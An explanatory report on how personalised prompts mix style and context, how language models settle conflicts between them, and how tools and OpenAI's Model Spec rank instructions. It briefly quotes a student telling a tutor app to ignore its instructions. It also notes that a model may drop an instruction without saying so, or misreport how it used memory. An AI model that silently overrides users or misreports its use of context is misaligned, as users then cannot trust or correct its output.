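# Separating style from context in personalised prompts, and which instruction wins when they conflict

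## How a personalised prompt is put together

Personalising a language model means giving it information about a person or an organisation, in addition to the request itself, so that the resulting text suits them. Some of that information describes how the text should sound, such as formal, chatty or brief, and some describes its context, such as the facts, the readers and the occasion. Many products collect the two separately, with a menu for tone and a box for background. Both end up in the same prompt, the text that goes into the model as input, where they can contradict each other. When they do, the output follows one and drops the other, or mixes them, and the user often isn't notified. Which one prevails depends partly on things users seldom see, such as how the software assembles the prompt.

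### One sequence of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Software joins the messages into one string and inserts short markers that show where each message begins and its author's role. The usual roles are the user, the assistant (the model itself) and the system, whose messages tell the model how to act.

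In the guide's worked example, the system message contains an instruction to respond in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Assembly joins the two messages, one after the other, into a single string that ends with a marker opening the assistant's turn. The model continues the string by correctly answering, in pirate talk, that a human can't eat any.

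The markers work because developers trained the model on text that contained them. Hugging Face shows two chat models built on the same base model that use different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones would make either model drastically worse. The markers in these examples identify who wrote each message, but they don't separate style from subject matter. Text from a style box and a context box becomes part of the same prompt, and if both land in the same message, only the product's wording around them ("write in this style", "keep this in mind") distinguishes them.

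### The parts and their names

Style is how a text is written: its tone, voice, word choice, sentence and paragraph structure, and often its format. Context is the material a text should draw on, such as facts, setting, audience, source documents and the situation of the task. "Context" also has a technical sense, meaning all the tokens the model processes at once. For that reason, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) discourage using the word for background material in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, and prefer "additional information". Their example is the sender's name and position in a request for an email.

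A persona is a role or character that the prompt assigns to the model, such as a cardiologist or a shepherd. It usually combines style and content. Personas affect tone and vocabulary "and sometimes content expertise", according to Aalto University's *Clear Instructions and Context*, a page from a course on working with language models.

Other parts of the prompt outlast a single request. The system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. A developer usually writes it, and the user usually cannot see it. Custom instructions are instructions that a user saves once and the product adds to every conversation. A user profile is stored information about the user (facts, preferences, memories of earlier chats) that the product adds to later prompts.

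In real products, style and context overlap. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions as covering both what ChatGPT should know about the user (context) and how the user prefers it to respond (style). Mistral's *Set custom instructions* compares them to a brief profile with the user's role, domain and preferred output style. The same window has a separate setting for tone, so a user can choose one tone there and describe another in the instructions.

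The prompt template is the fixed wording into which a product inserts all this. For *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) collected 2,163 templates from open-source applications and had a language model label their parts. About 87% contained a directive (the task), 56% context, 40% an output format or style, 36% constraints and 28% a role. The role and directive usually came first and examples last. Humans checked a sample of the labels and found a precision of 86%, so the shares are approximate. The 40% figure is also a poor measure of how many templates specify tone, because Mao and colleagues count format and style as one component. Apart from ordinary text, the most common format was JSON, a notation meant for programs to read.

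### An invented example

Take an invented case. A manager at a printing firm uses a writing assistant with two boxes. The style box, which the manager filled in months ago, reads "warm, playful, short sentences". Into the context box the manager pastes a formal notice of redundancies (layoffs), and then asks for an email to staff. The product's template joins the three, and this text goes into the model:

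> You are a writing assistant. Write in this style: warm, playful, short sentences. If relevant, keep this background in mind: NOTICE OF PROPOSED REDUNDANCIES. Following a review of its operations, the Company proposes to make 40 of its 210 positions redundant with effect from 31 March. Consultation with employee representatives will commence on 12 January. The Company will notify affected employees individually in writing. Write an email to staff about this.

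The joining phrases resemble those in a research editor that Yeh, Ramos and colleagues (2024) describe in *GhostWriter*. The template's wording makes the style an order and the background something to bear in mind "if relevant". The manager saw two similar boxes and had no way of knowing about this difference.

Several replies are possible. A cheerful draft follows the style box to the letter:

> Hi team! Big changes ahead. We're waving goodbye to 40 roles on 31 March. Chats with your reps kick off on 12 January. Watch your inbox!

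A formal draft takes over the register of the notice:

> Dear colleagues,
> After a review of operations, the Company proposes to make 40 of its 210 positions redundant from 31 March. Consultation with employee representatives will begin on 12 January. The Company will write to each affected employee individually.

A gentle draft keeps "warm" and "short sentences" and gives up "playful":

> Dear all, I have hard news. We plan to cut 40 of our 210 jobs on 31 March. Talks with your representatives start on 12 January. If this affects your job, we will write to you personally. I know this is a shock. You can come and talk to me any time this week.

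Most managers would probably send the gentle draft. In the cheerful and formal drafts, one side wins outright, which this report calls dominance. The formal draft also shows leakage, because it picks up the tone of a context source although nobody asked for it. In every draft, the assistant settles the clash in the prompt without telling the manager, which is called silent arbitration. It could instead ask whether "playful" still applies, or add a line saying that it left it out.

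### Four kinds of conflict

In the staff email, the style instruction conflicts with the formal tone of the notice given as context. The notice contains no instruction to write formally, so one might expect a model to use it only as a source of facts.

*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reported that language models assign higher probability to tokens that already appear in the prompt, even random ones, an effect called contextual entrainment. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the finding to whole sentences. They put a statement such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. Across 26 models, this made the statement more probable as an answer, and the same held for false statements such as "Tokyo is part of France". The effect was weaker in larger models. Both papers measured repeated wording,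 so their findings apply to tone only to the extent that tone comes from particular phrases, such as the formal phrases in a formal notice.

Studies of conversation come closer to measuring style. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) used logs of real ChatGPT conversations to measure how much more likely a reply is to contain a feature when the preceding message contains it. In English, ChatGPT scored 0.442 for common nouns and its users scored 0.141. For function words such as pronouns and articles, which people choose with little thought, the scores were 0.068 and 0.035. Function words are better evidence of style matching, because a shared noun may reflect a shared topic as much as a copied style. The gap between ChatGPT and its users is smaller for these words. The logs also come from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An earlier experiment, *Do language models accommodate their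 users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), had 16 models continue dialogues between people. The models often matched the preceding text more closely than the original speakers had, though instruction-trained models generally did so less than those without that training. None of these studies tested a pasted document against an explicit style instruction, which is the manager's situation.

Two style instructions can also conflict. Suppose the firm requests a restrained, professional tone in its system prompt, while the manager requests a playful one in their box. Company rules that rank the sources of instructions address this case, but they don't help when the same person wrote both instructions. A manager might request replies that are both "warm" and "as brief as possible" in the same box, but warm replies tend to include explanation and reassurance, which the request for brevity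 rules out.

A persona can conflict with an explicit constraint on the task. If the template opens with "You are an experienced employment lawyer" and the manager wants three sentences without legal terms, the two conflict because a lawyer's email would name the employees' rights and qualify every statement. This is easy to miss when reading the prompt through, because the persona implies legal terms without asking for them. How strongly the persona shows may also depend on small differences in wording. In one example from Aalto University, a request that began "As Yoda" produced Yoda's inverted syntax mainly in the opening phrases, while "Imagine you are Yoda" produced it throughout.

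Finally, a stored preference can contradict the present request. The manager's custom instructions might ask for emoji and at most 60 words, while today's task is a full account of the consultation process. This conflict differs from the others because the preference predates the request. The user may have forgotten it, or may never have written it if the product saved it from an earlier chat. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT personalities describes a related conflict, in which a saved memory that asks for serious replies "may override or reduce the visible traits" of the personality the user has selected. Instructions during a conversation can also alter those traits. Because the page says only that the memory "may" override them, the user can't predict which will prevail.

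One prompt can contain several of these conflicts. The manager's style box is months old, so the staff email also involves a stored preference that conflicts with a present request.

### Where style ends and content begins

To sort conflicts this way, someone has to tell which parts of a prompt concern style and which concern content. This is difficult even before a model is involved.

Computational linguists faced this difficulty in text style transfer, an older research task of rewriting a text in a new style while keeping its content. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, define the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of a new text t′ given the original t and a desired attribute s, such as informality. Early work treated it as a kind of translation, for instance between Shakespeare's English and modern English. Later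 systems tried to remove the style from an internal representation of the text and insert another. Some researchers gave up on separating style from content because they considered it both hard to achieve and unnecessary.

Troiano and colleagues class several styles as borderline because changing them loses a good deal of content. One of their examples turns a British sentence into an American one by changing "the BMA's own study" to "the F.D.A.'s own study". This replaces the British Medical Association with the US drug regulator, so the sentence makes a different factual claim. Researchers also disagree about whether sentiment is a style. The review *Text Style Transfer* (2020) lists it among the most popular benchmarks for the task but acknowledges that it may not be style at all. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) considers defining content as what a text is about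 and style as everything else. It finds that sentiment would then count as content, since changing it changes what the text says. The manager's "playful" raises the same problem, because staff would read a cheerful email about 40 lost jobs as a statement of how the firm regards them.

Audience is also part of both style and context. People shift their style to fit their listeners, but different listeners also need different facts. In an example on Aalto University's course page, a model explains machine learning to kindergarten children using toy blocks and a robot friend. The version for policymakers covers biased data and accountability, which the children's version leaves out.

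Format is just as hard to classify, because it can change what content a reply needs. A table of job losses by department needs figures for each department, and the notice contains none. Yet OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* groups formatting with warmth, enthusiasm and emoji as adjustable traits of a reply, as if it were purely a matter of style. Technical vocabulary also carries content. "Consultation" in the notice refers to a formal process, which "chats" in the cheerful draft does not. Level of detail affects content too. To stay short, the cheerful draft left out the total of 210 positions, so readers can't tell how large the cut is. The instruction to be warm led the gentle draft to add a promise of an open door, which is not in the notice.

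The overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024) reports that some style transfer methods assumed each token carries either style or content, but not both. That assumption fails for a word like "chats", which carries style as well as content. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) reports that authorship researchers still don't know whether the two can be separated at all. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) starts from the intuition that they are only partly separate inside a language model, and gets better imitations of an author by suppressing some of the directions in the model's internal activity that carry content.

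The difficulty of separating style from content also affects measurement. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise style from parallel translations of the Bible, varying how much content the styles shared. Classifiers trained on styles with little shared content did worse once the content cues were gone, because they had been recognising subject matter along with style. An automatic score for how well an output keeps to a requested style can go wrong in the same way.

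## A user study of writers with separate boxes for style and context

The manager in the invented example had two boxes but could not see how the software combined them. Yeh and colleagues put real writers in a similar position with their editor, GhostWriter, which has one page for style and another for context. Eighteen people used it for two writing tasks, thinking aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. The study is the clearest record so far of people trying to keep style and context apart. Yeh and colleagues also published the editor's prompt templates, so readers can compare what the writers believed about the two pages with what the model received.

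### The editor

GhostWriter looks like an ordinary word processor. After every 100 new characters, it sends the document to a language model, which describes the document's style. By default, the description covers tone, voice, word choice, sentence structure and paragraph structure. The model then compares the new description with the old one, and the editor adopts the new one only if the two differ by more than 3 points on a scale of 10.

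Writers can edit the description on the style page like any other document and add traits of their own. They can also highlight a passage, mark it as liked or disliked and give a reason, and the model takes this feedback into account in its next description. A history page lists earlier styles and lets the writer restore one. A lock stops the automatic updates.

The context page can hold anything from facts about a city to a list of characters, and it changes only when the user edits it. Style, by contrast, changes as a by-product of writing. The prototype keeps one style and one context for all documents. Eight participants asked for it to store several styles or offer ready-made ones.

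### Two writing tasks

The 18 participants all worked for one large technology company, in jobs that involve a lot of writing. Most were content designers, user-experience researchers or communications managers. Fifteen had used generative AI for less than a year, and ten said they didn't usually attach background documents to their prompts.

Each person took part in two one-hour sessions. In the first, they had about 30 minutes to edit a draft post about Seattle to match the style of an invented travel blog. The client also wanted the post to reach younger readers. In the second, they had about 45 minutes to write a short story, such as one about friends trapped in a haunted mansion, in the style of a sample they had brought. For both sessions, Yeh and colleagues put some starting material on the context page.

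On average, the style description changed 6.71 times per task. Of these changes, 3.39 were automatic, 1.87 came from direct edits and 1.45 came from requests for a fresh analysis. Participants opened the style page about five times in each task, but they viewed the context page an average of 0.86 times while editing and 4.41 times while writing a story. This is probably because the Seattle draft already contained its facts, while a story still needs a setting and characters. Page views measure attention and are weak evidence of how much either page affected the text.

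After each task, participants rated the editor on a five-point scale. The average was 4.00 for feeling in control, 3.92 for understanding the system's behaviour and 3.75 for being able to communicate the intended style. These are good scores, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether two pages gave people more control than a single box would have. Yeh and colleagues built GhostWriter as a design probe, a prototype for drawing out reactions and ideas, rather than to compare it with other tools.

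### Which page to use, and which one wins

Some participants didn't at first understand how the two pages related. P04 was not "sure if I should put [information] in the context or the style". P15 was "trying to understand how style impacted context when they were conflicting in tone". P16 guessed that "the style has more influence than the context". Yeh and colleagues don't say how many people were confused. They describe the difficulty as initial, so it may have eased with practice. They also caution that remarks made while thinking aloud may not reflect what someone really thinks. The quotes are good evidence that experienced writers have these questions, but they don't reliably show how often.

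P04's uncertainty is understandable, given how much style and context overlap. When participants suggested improvements, P04 wanted separate style fields for "voice, tone, audience, etc.", and P15 proposed variables such as audience or venue. Both treated audience as part of style. The editing task may have encouraged this, because the client wanted the writer to use style to reach younger readers.

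P15's remark describes the same kind of conflict as the staff email, and the editor didn't show P15 how the model would resolve it. P03 had a different complaint, that the system would "take the context literally" rather than use it as material for a story. P03's complaint seems to contradict P16's guess, but both could be right if the context page strongly affected the story's facts but not its tone.

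Even the style page alone caused some confusion. P15 didn't know whether the refresh button would extract a style from the document or apply the current style to it. P14 expected existing text to change whenever the style did, but GhostWriter never rewrites a document unless the user asks. A writer who expected this could change the style and conclude that the page had no effect.

### What the model received

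Four commands in GhostWriter produce text. They all use the style page, but only two use the context page:

| Command | Style page | Context page | Text from the document | Average uses per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a selected passage | yes | no | the passage | 3.52 (both tasks together) |
| Apply a typed prompt to a selected passage | yes | no | the passage | 4.57 editing, 3.47 story |
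| Continue the text | yes | yes | the text so far | 1.14 editing, 2.59 story |
| Generate text from a typed prompt at the cursor | yes | yes | none | 1.14 editing, 5.18 story |

If people rewrote passages about equally often in both tasks, commands without context made up roughly three quarters of all uses during editing, so the context page made no difference for most of that task. P16 may have guessed as they did because style had more influence with these commands, which left the context out of the prompt. Yeh and colleagues don't report which command P16 had in mind.

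The same would happen to the manager. If they selected a paragraph of the staff email and chose "rewrite", the model would receive that paragraph and the words "warm, playful, short sentences", but not the redundancy notice. Unless the paragraph itself mentioned job losses, nothing in the prompt would indicate that the playfulness should be toned down.

Five participants also found that the editor sometimes didn't take the surrounding text into account. P02, for example, wanted it to continue a post but got a new beginning. As the last row of the table shows, a prompt at the cursor was sent with the style and the context page but without the document, so the model had no text to continue. These participants expected "context" to include what they had already written, but on the screen it meant only the context page.

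### How the templates treat style and context

A style update starts with a system message that casts the model as a literary critic. The model must describe the five traits in three to five sentences, using examples from the text as evidence for tone, voice and word choice, without mentioning the topic, theme, genre or names of characters. These requirements are hard to reconcile because a quoted example usually includes some subject matter. If the model illustrates playful word choice with a phrase about someone called Mary, Mary becomes part of the style description.

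Yeh and colleagues evidently anticipated this. The templates that generate new text contain a second safeguard, an instruction not to include, refer to or summarise any part of the style description. They give the example of a character named Mary in the style description, whom the model should leave out unless the prompt asks for her. The separation thus depends on the model obeying two plain-English instructions, and the study didn't measure how often it did.

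For a prompt at the cursor, the system message begins with "You are a ghostwriter who must generate new text using this writing style", followed by the style description. The next line is "If relevant, keep this context in mind when generating text", followed by the context page. The user's request goes into a separate message. The template for continuing a text also opens with the style and the word "must", but the context comes only at the end, after a long list of rules.

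As in the manager's template, the style is an order and the context is optional, which could favour style. "Keep in mind" also leaves it unclear whether the model should take facts from the context, match its mood or adjust the style to suit the occasion. On a literal reading, the model should keep to the tone on the style page and use the context for facts, so style would win the conflict P15 described and the manager would get the cheerful email about redundancies.

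But the template's wording may matter less than it seems. The style page holds a short description, while the context page can hold several paragraphs of prose. Contextual entrainment could pull the output towards the wording of that prose, whatever the template requires. P03's complaint also suggests that the model did not treat the context as optional.

P16's guess fits the templates, but Yeh and colleagues never tested it. They would have had to swap the two phrases, or give the pages opposing tones and count which one prevailed. They write that they did not try to optimise the prompts, and that they checked them informally by reading the outputs and having GPT-4 rate some of them. GPT-4 also generated the text in the study, and newer models may treat the same wording differently.

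P04's question is also more important than it looks, because the templates mishandle information entered on the wrong page. If the manager types "consultation begins on 12 January" on the style page, the model might leave out the date, because it is instructed not to include any part of the style description. If the manager instead writes "keep the tone serious" on the context page, the model is instructed to consider it if relevant, while the playful style remains compulsory. A manual edit to the style page may also be lost. The template for extracting a style has slots for the document and for likes and dislikes, but none for the existing description, so the next update could replace the edit unless the manager had locked the style.

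### Other ways to divide a prompt

Later writing tools divide the prompt differently. *Script&Shift* (Siddiqui, Pea and Subramonyam, 2025) starts each project with a layer for the writer's goal, audience, topic and intent, to which the writer can attach documents. This groups audience with context, whereas P04 and P15 would have put it with style. A separate helper for tone, "Tone Tara", makes stylistic suggestions on request. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the task from the user's preferences, which include tone, audience, length, format and content rules such as "no jargon". A writer who switches between these tools has to relearn where each kind of instruction goes.

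*Textoshop* (Masson, Kim and Chevalier, 2024) separates tone from the text itself, using an interface based on drawing software. The writer picks a tone as if it were a colour and organises pieces of text in layers. Participants in the study edited text more successfully than with existing tools and preferred the new interface. However, a general tone control doesn't take account of why a text needs a certain tone, so a manager who chose a warm tone for the staff email could still get the wrong kind of warmth.

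*PersonaMail* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the situation to work out the tone. The writer first enters the purpose of an email without mentioning tone. The software then shows a selection of 14 factors, such as how well the two people know each other, who has more power and how urgent the matter is. The writer chooses from the suggested options and can add comments, for instance that they don't know the recipient well enough to discuss personal matters. In GhostWriter, most of this information would belong on the context page, where the model could ignore it.

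Sixteen writers rated their first drafts from PersonaMail an average of 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for drafts from a chat window with the same model. They considered about 11 factors in PersonaMail's panel, but mentioned fewer than three when they wrote their own prompts. They also reported about a quarter less mental workload with PersonaMail. However, their first email took longer with it, at almost 18 minutes including revision, compared with about 15 and a half in the chat window. Everyone used the chat window first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The ratings are also limited because they came from the people who wrote the emails.

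PersonaMail also addresses the problem of the manager's months-old style setting. Writers can save the factors behind a successful email and reuse them. A model then determines which ones still apply. For example, a difference in power might stay the same while the purpose changes from an apology to a request. Writers can see and correct the adapted factors before the software produces a draft. Participants changed 1.59 factors on average when they reused a saved set. Writers can therefore catch an outdated preference if they keep checking. One participant said they answered carefully the first time, only verified the settings the second time, and trusted the system more by the third.

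*Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026) describes a tool for writing software tutorials in which writers choose by hand which earlier material goes into a prompt. Writers had complained that in ordinary chats the model returned to topics from days before. With the new tool, however, two participants forgot to add material and got replies that missed the intended context. One writer would have preferred the tool to include everything by default and let them remove some of it.

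### Showing what each instruction does

P15 wanted to know how one instruction affected another. The technique that Zhang and colleagues developed, Malleable Prompting, gives a partial answer. It turns phrases in a prompt, such as "funny" or "add a table", into sliders, switches and menus. For a slider, the software computes the probability of each possible next token twice, with and without the phrase. The influence of a phrase a on a token x is the difference between the logarithms:

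F(a, x) = log p(x | task, a, text so far) − log p(x | task, text so far)

The slider multiplies this difference by a number between 0 and 3. At 0 the phrase has no effect, at 1 it has its normal effect, and higher values exaggerate it. When several sliders are active, the software adds their weighted effects. If "playful" makes a word more likely and "formal" makes it less likely, the slider settings determine how much each phrase counts. Users can't set these weights directly in an ordinary prompt.

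The software also highlights the words that each slider encouraged or discouraged. One of the 12 participants, P01, used this to discover that two parts of a prompt conflicted, because emphasising the contributions of a piece of work reduced factual accuracy. A model usually resolves this kind of conflict without showing the user. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the tool 6.25 for helping them understand how changes to a prompt affected the output, compared with 3.25 for ordinary prompting. They were also slightly better at reproducing texts with given characteristics, meeting an average of 3.61 of 4 criteria with the tool and 3.31 with ordinary prompting.

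The highlights are only a rough guide. When Zhang and colleagues moved a slider, the probability of a highlighted word changed in the predicted direction 81% of the time, compared with 67% for words the software had marked as neutral. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so they used a small open model, Qwen3-8B.

Sliders don't necessarily isolate a style either. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) lets users adjust a model's responses with sliders instead of rewording the prompt. The software generates 30 responses to the same prompt, finds the main ways in which the model's internal activity varies between them, and gives each one a slider with a label such as "Formality". Moving a slider shifts that activity in the corresponding direction while the model writes. Sixteen participants found this much less effort than prompting. But their median rating for whether the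 sliders changed only what their labels described was 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above the neutral midpoint. Most checked the results in a view that marked every change to the text. Nine participants said the sliders gave them more control, and seven said prompting did.

In GhostWriter, clearer template wording might settle which page should take precedence, but a request for warmth could still have side effects, such as changing the length or level of detail of an email. The DimSteer result suggests that such effects can persist when the style control is no longer a sentence in the prompt. It doesn't establish how large they are, because it comes from participants' impressions of one small model.

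### Judging whether the voice is right

A writer can provide a sample of their own writing instead of describing a style. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested this with 176 people in *Who Owns the Text?*. Each person wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona that coached them on style and tone. For half the participants, the suggestions also drew on a sample of their earlier writing. On a seven-point scale, people's sense of ownership was about 0.85 to 1 point lower for the texts they wrote with AI. The writing sample restored about 0.43 points, and participants who had provided one used more of the suggested text.

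The cover-letter task included both Emma and a writing sample, two sources of style that could conflict. The ownership scores don't show which one the suggestions followed. They also can't isolate the effect of the persona, because Emma appeared only in that task. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), most writers likewise preferred an assistant that had a sample of their writing, although they also saw drawbacks for an authentic voice.

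Feeling that a text is your own is different from the text being in your style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) separated content from style. Participants supplied the details for personal texts such as wedding vows or an apology, a model wrote a draft without any style instruction, and the participants then edited it to sound like themselves. For comparison, they also wrote other texts without help. The analysis covered 81 people and measured similarity in style automatically.

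Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style and away from the model's, but the edited texts remained closer to the model's style than to the participants' unassisted writing. The participants nevertheless considered the edited drafts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. GhostWriter's rating of 3.75 for communicating an intended style also depends on its users' own impressions, because the prototype didn't score how close a text came to the intended style. P15 had asked for such a score.

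## What AI companies say should win

GhostWriter's users had to guess whether the style page or the context page would prevail. Some AI companies publish rules that rank conflicting instructions in their own products, but their models may not follow them. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI has built a test with 596 prompts to compare its models with 225 clauses of the document, on average fewer than three per clause. Only experiments can show how far models obey these rules. The rules still matter because OpenAI trains its models to follow its own, and because a confused user has no other official answer to look up.

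### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and the newest version dates from 29 October 2026. That version groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address.

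The new version also has an updated "chain of command", OpenAI's name for the ranking that settles conflicts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update seems to have changed little. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with an older one and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". The wording of October 2025 is therefore still a good guide to how it works. It has five levels, from highest to lowest:

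- Root: rules that nobody can override, mostly bans, for instance on contributing to catastrophes or breaking the law. They come only from the Spec itself.
- System: rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by type of user, for example by age.
- Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on OpenAI's models.
- User: instructions from the person using the application.
- Guideline: defaults set by OpenAI that give way to hints in the conversation.

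A conversation also contains text with no authority, such as quotations, web pages the model has looked up and the model's own earlier replies.

OpenAI wants the model to collect every instruction in its Model Spec and in the unquoted text of the conversation, and to give each one the authority level of its source. The model should then discard any instruction that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. An instruction's level depends on who gave it, so instructions about style and content are ranked the same way.

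In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints but never full solutions, and a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints. In another, the assistant in a recipe app declines to discuss sports news because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions, even though they don't ban the subject. In this part of the Spec, the examples of developers overruling users all concern what an assistant may do or discuss. None covers a developer who wants a restrained tone and a user who wants a playful one. The developer's tone should win because developers outrank users, unless the developer meant it only as a starting point that users could change.

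Users often can't check this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they may not know that developer or system messages exist. In ChatGPT, OpenAI sometimes acts as the developer too.

### Defaults that need an explicit override, and guidelines that don't

OpenAI assigns its own preferences about its models' behaviour to different levels, which determine how easily a user can change them. A user-level default holds until a user or developer explicitly overrides it. A guideline can also be overridden implicitly, by "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning swearing.

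What the pirate persona implies works in the user's favour here, but a persona's implications can also work against the user. In the earlier conflict with the employment-lawyer persona, the manager explicitly bans legal terms, but the implied intent behind the developer's instruction outranks that ban. The outcome then depends on what the developer wanted from the persona. A developer who only wanted accurate advice would not object to plain words, but one who wanted every email to read like a lawyer's would object.

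OpenAI puts as many of its rules as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. It says it writes defaults down because a model that had to derive them from general principles each time would be less predictable. These aims conflict. When hints can override a guideline, people will often get what they meant without having to spell it out, but they can't know in advance which hints will count.

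Under a further rule, customisation in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override a principle above the guideline level. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version keeps the group of commitments that includes this rule. Under this rule, a ready-made personality could relax the guideline on swearing but not a higher-level rule. The status of a user's own custom instructions is less clear. They are a form of customisation, but they are also explicit user instructions, which can override user-level defaults.

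In October 2026 OpenAI also removed most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. Style should now depend more on what users prefer, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site. The cuts also reduced passages that asked the model to "love humanity" and "be curious". Mowshowitz objects that these concern character, not style. Researchers disagree similarly over whether sentiment is a style. The classification matters because users can more easily change whatever OpenAI classes as style.

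### Two instructions at the same level

When two instructions have the same rank, the one in the later message wins, whether it contradicts the earlier one or makes it irrelevant, for instance by changing the context of the request. If the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to lean towards assuming that earlier messages still apply, taking into account cues such as how much time has passed.

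An early instruction can also lose because it has been cut from the prompt. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. This may remove a style instruction from the start of the chat, and the user may not notice.

The rule about later messages doesn't help when both instructions are in the same message, such as the manager's request for replies that are "warm" and "as brief as possible". Under the Spec, the model should work out what the higher authority and the overall purpose of the situation imply; there is no rule that the last sentence wins. If the intent remains unclear, the model should give an answer that works on several readings or make a safe guess, and state its assumptions or ask questions "as appropriate". It should lean towards asking if the user seems to have made a mistake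 and the next step could have serious consequences. Drafting an email rarely has serious consequences, though sending one can.

OpenAI's rules also cover silent arbitration. A model should openly say so when an instruction is beyond its abilities, but it "should typically" ignore an instruction that loses to another one. The October 2025 wording therefore allows silence in ordinary conflicts, so a model could drop "playful" from the staff email without comment.

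### Memories and inferred preferences

The newest version has a section called "Consider context carefully", which covers memories, earlier chats, files and tool results. According to KIberblick, the main rule for conflicts is that a preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If ChatGPT has inferred from past chats that the manager likes jokes, but the manager asks for a serious email, the email should be serious.

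Other rules are meant to stop false preferences from forming. The model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and it should distinguish between what the user said and what it inferred. Before using available information, it should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is outdated, misinterpreted or unsuitable for the audience. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation and now asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not reveal the pregnancy. The same rule would apply if the manager had earlier discussed which employees were likely to lose their jobs and now wanted an email to the whole staff.

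This version covers disclosure in more detail. KIberblick reports that the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would be serious. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. The model should also fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context. Yet in Mowshowitz's summary of the same section, the model should work stored information into its replies "silently or naturally" when possible. These instructions are consistent if the model discloses its use of context only in doubtful cases and when users ask, but a user who doesn't suspect that a memory has changed the tone of an email has no reason to ask.

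KIberblick suggests testing the new rules by asking the model why it personalised a reply. This is a weak test, because a model that breaks the rules on memory may also misreport how it used memory. A better test would be to compare the reply with one produced with memory switched off.

### The settings in ChatGPT

OpenAI's help pages have separate rules for the menus and text boxes that ChatGPT users mostly deal with. The main menu sets a personality, a ready-made style such as Professional, Friendly or Quirky. OpenAI says the personality applies to conversation but not necessarily to what the user asks ChatGPT to produce, such as an email, a social media post, a résumé or code. For those, ChatGPT should match the user's instructions and the context. A user who has selected Friendly and asks for code to calculate shipping costs should get ordinary, functional code.

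In the sample replies on the page, the personality appears in the sentences around the code. The Cynical reply to a request for a maze game introduces a maze "so simple it makes Pac-Man look like an epic RPG", and the Efficient reply has no introduction.

OpenAI says a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates, but some of its sample answers also differ in content. When asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, Default begins with "Technically… maybe" and Candid with "not really". The personality descriptions also cover content, since Friendly is supposed to bring up trade-offs and Candid to point out risks and gaps. OpenAI chose these samples as illustrations, so they don't show how often a personality changes the substance of an answer.

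An instruction in the chat can weaken a personality's traits, as a conflicting memory can. Personalities are therefore weaker than the chain of command would suggest. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a change to one model's default personality as a system prompt update. System messages outrank users, yet a user can change the personality with a sentence, probably because OpenAI words it as a default. The higher-ranking instruction then determines whether users may change something, and in this case they may.

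Users can turn traits such as warmth and emoji use up or down through separate settings called characteristics. OpenAI says that these work "alongside" the personality, custom instructions and memories, but does not rank them. For example, a user could select the Efficient personality, which is meant to give answers without extra words, and also turn up enthusiasm. The user could not tell from the page which setting would take priority.

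OpenAI tries to keep characteristics from changing the content. Its descriptions of lower warmth and lower enthusiasm require replies to keep "the same response length and completeness", but its descriptions of higher warmth and enthusiasm don't. In the sample for job interviews, the less warm reply recommends researching the company and confirming logistics, and the warmer one mentions neither. This is again a single example, but a user who turned up warmth to get a kinder tone would probably not expect to lose advice.

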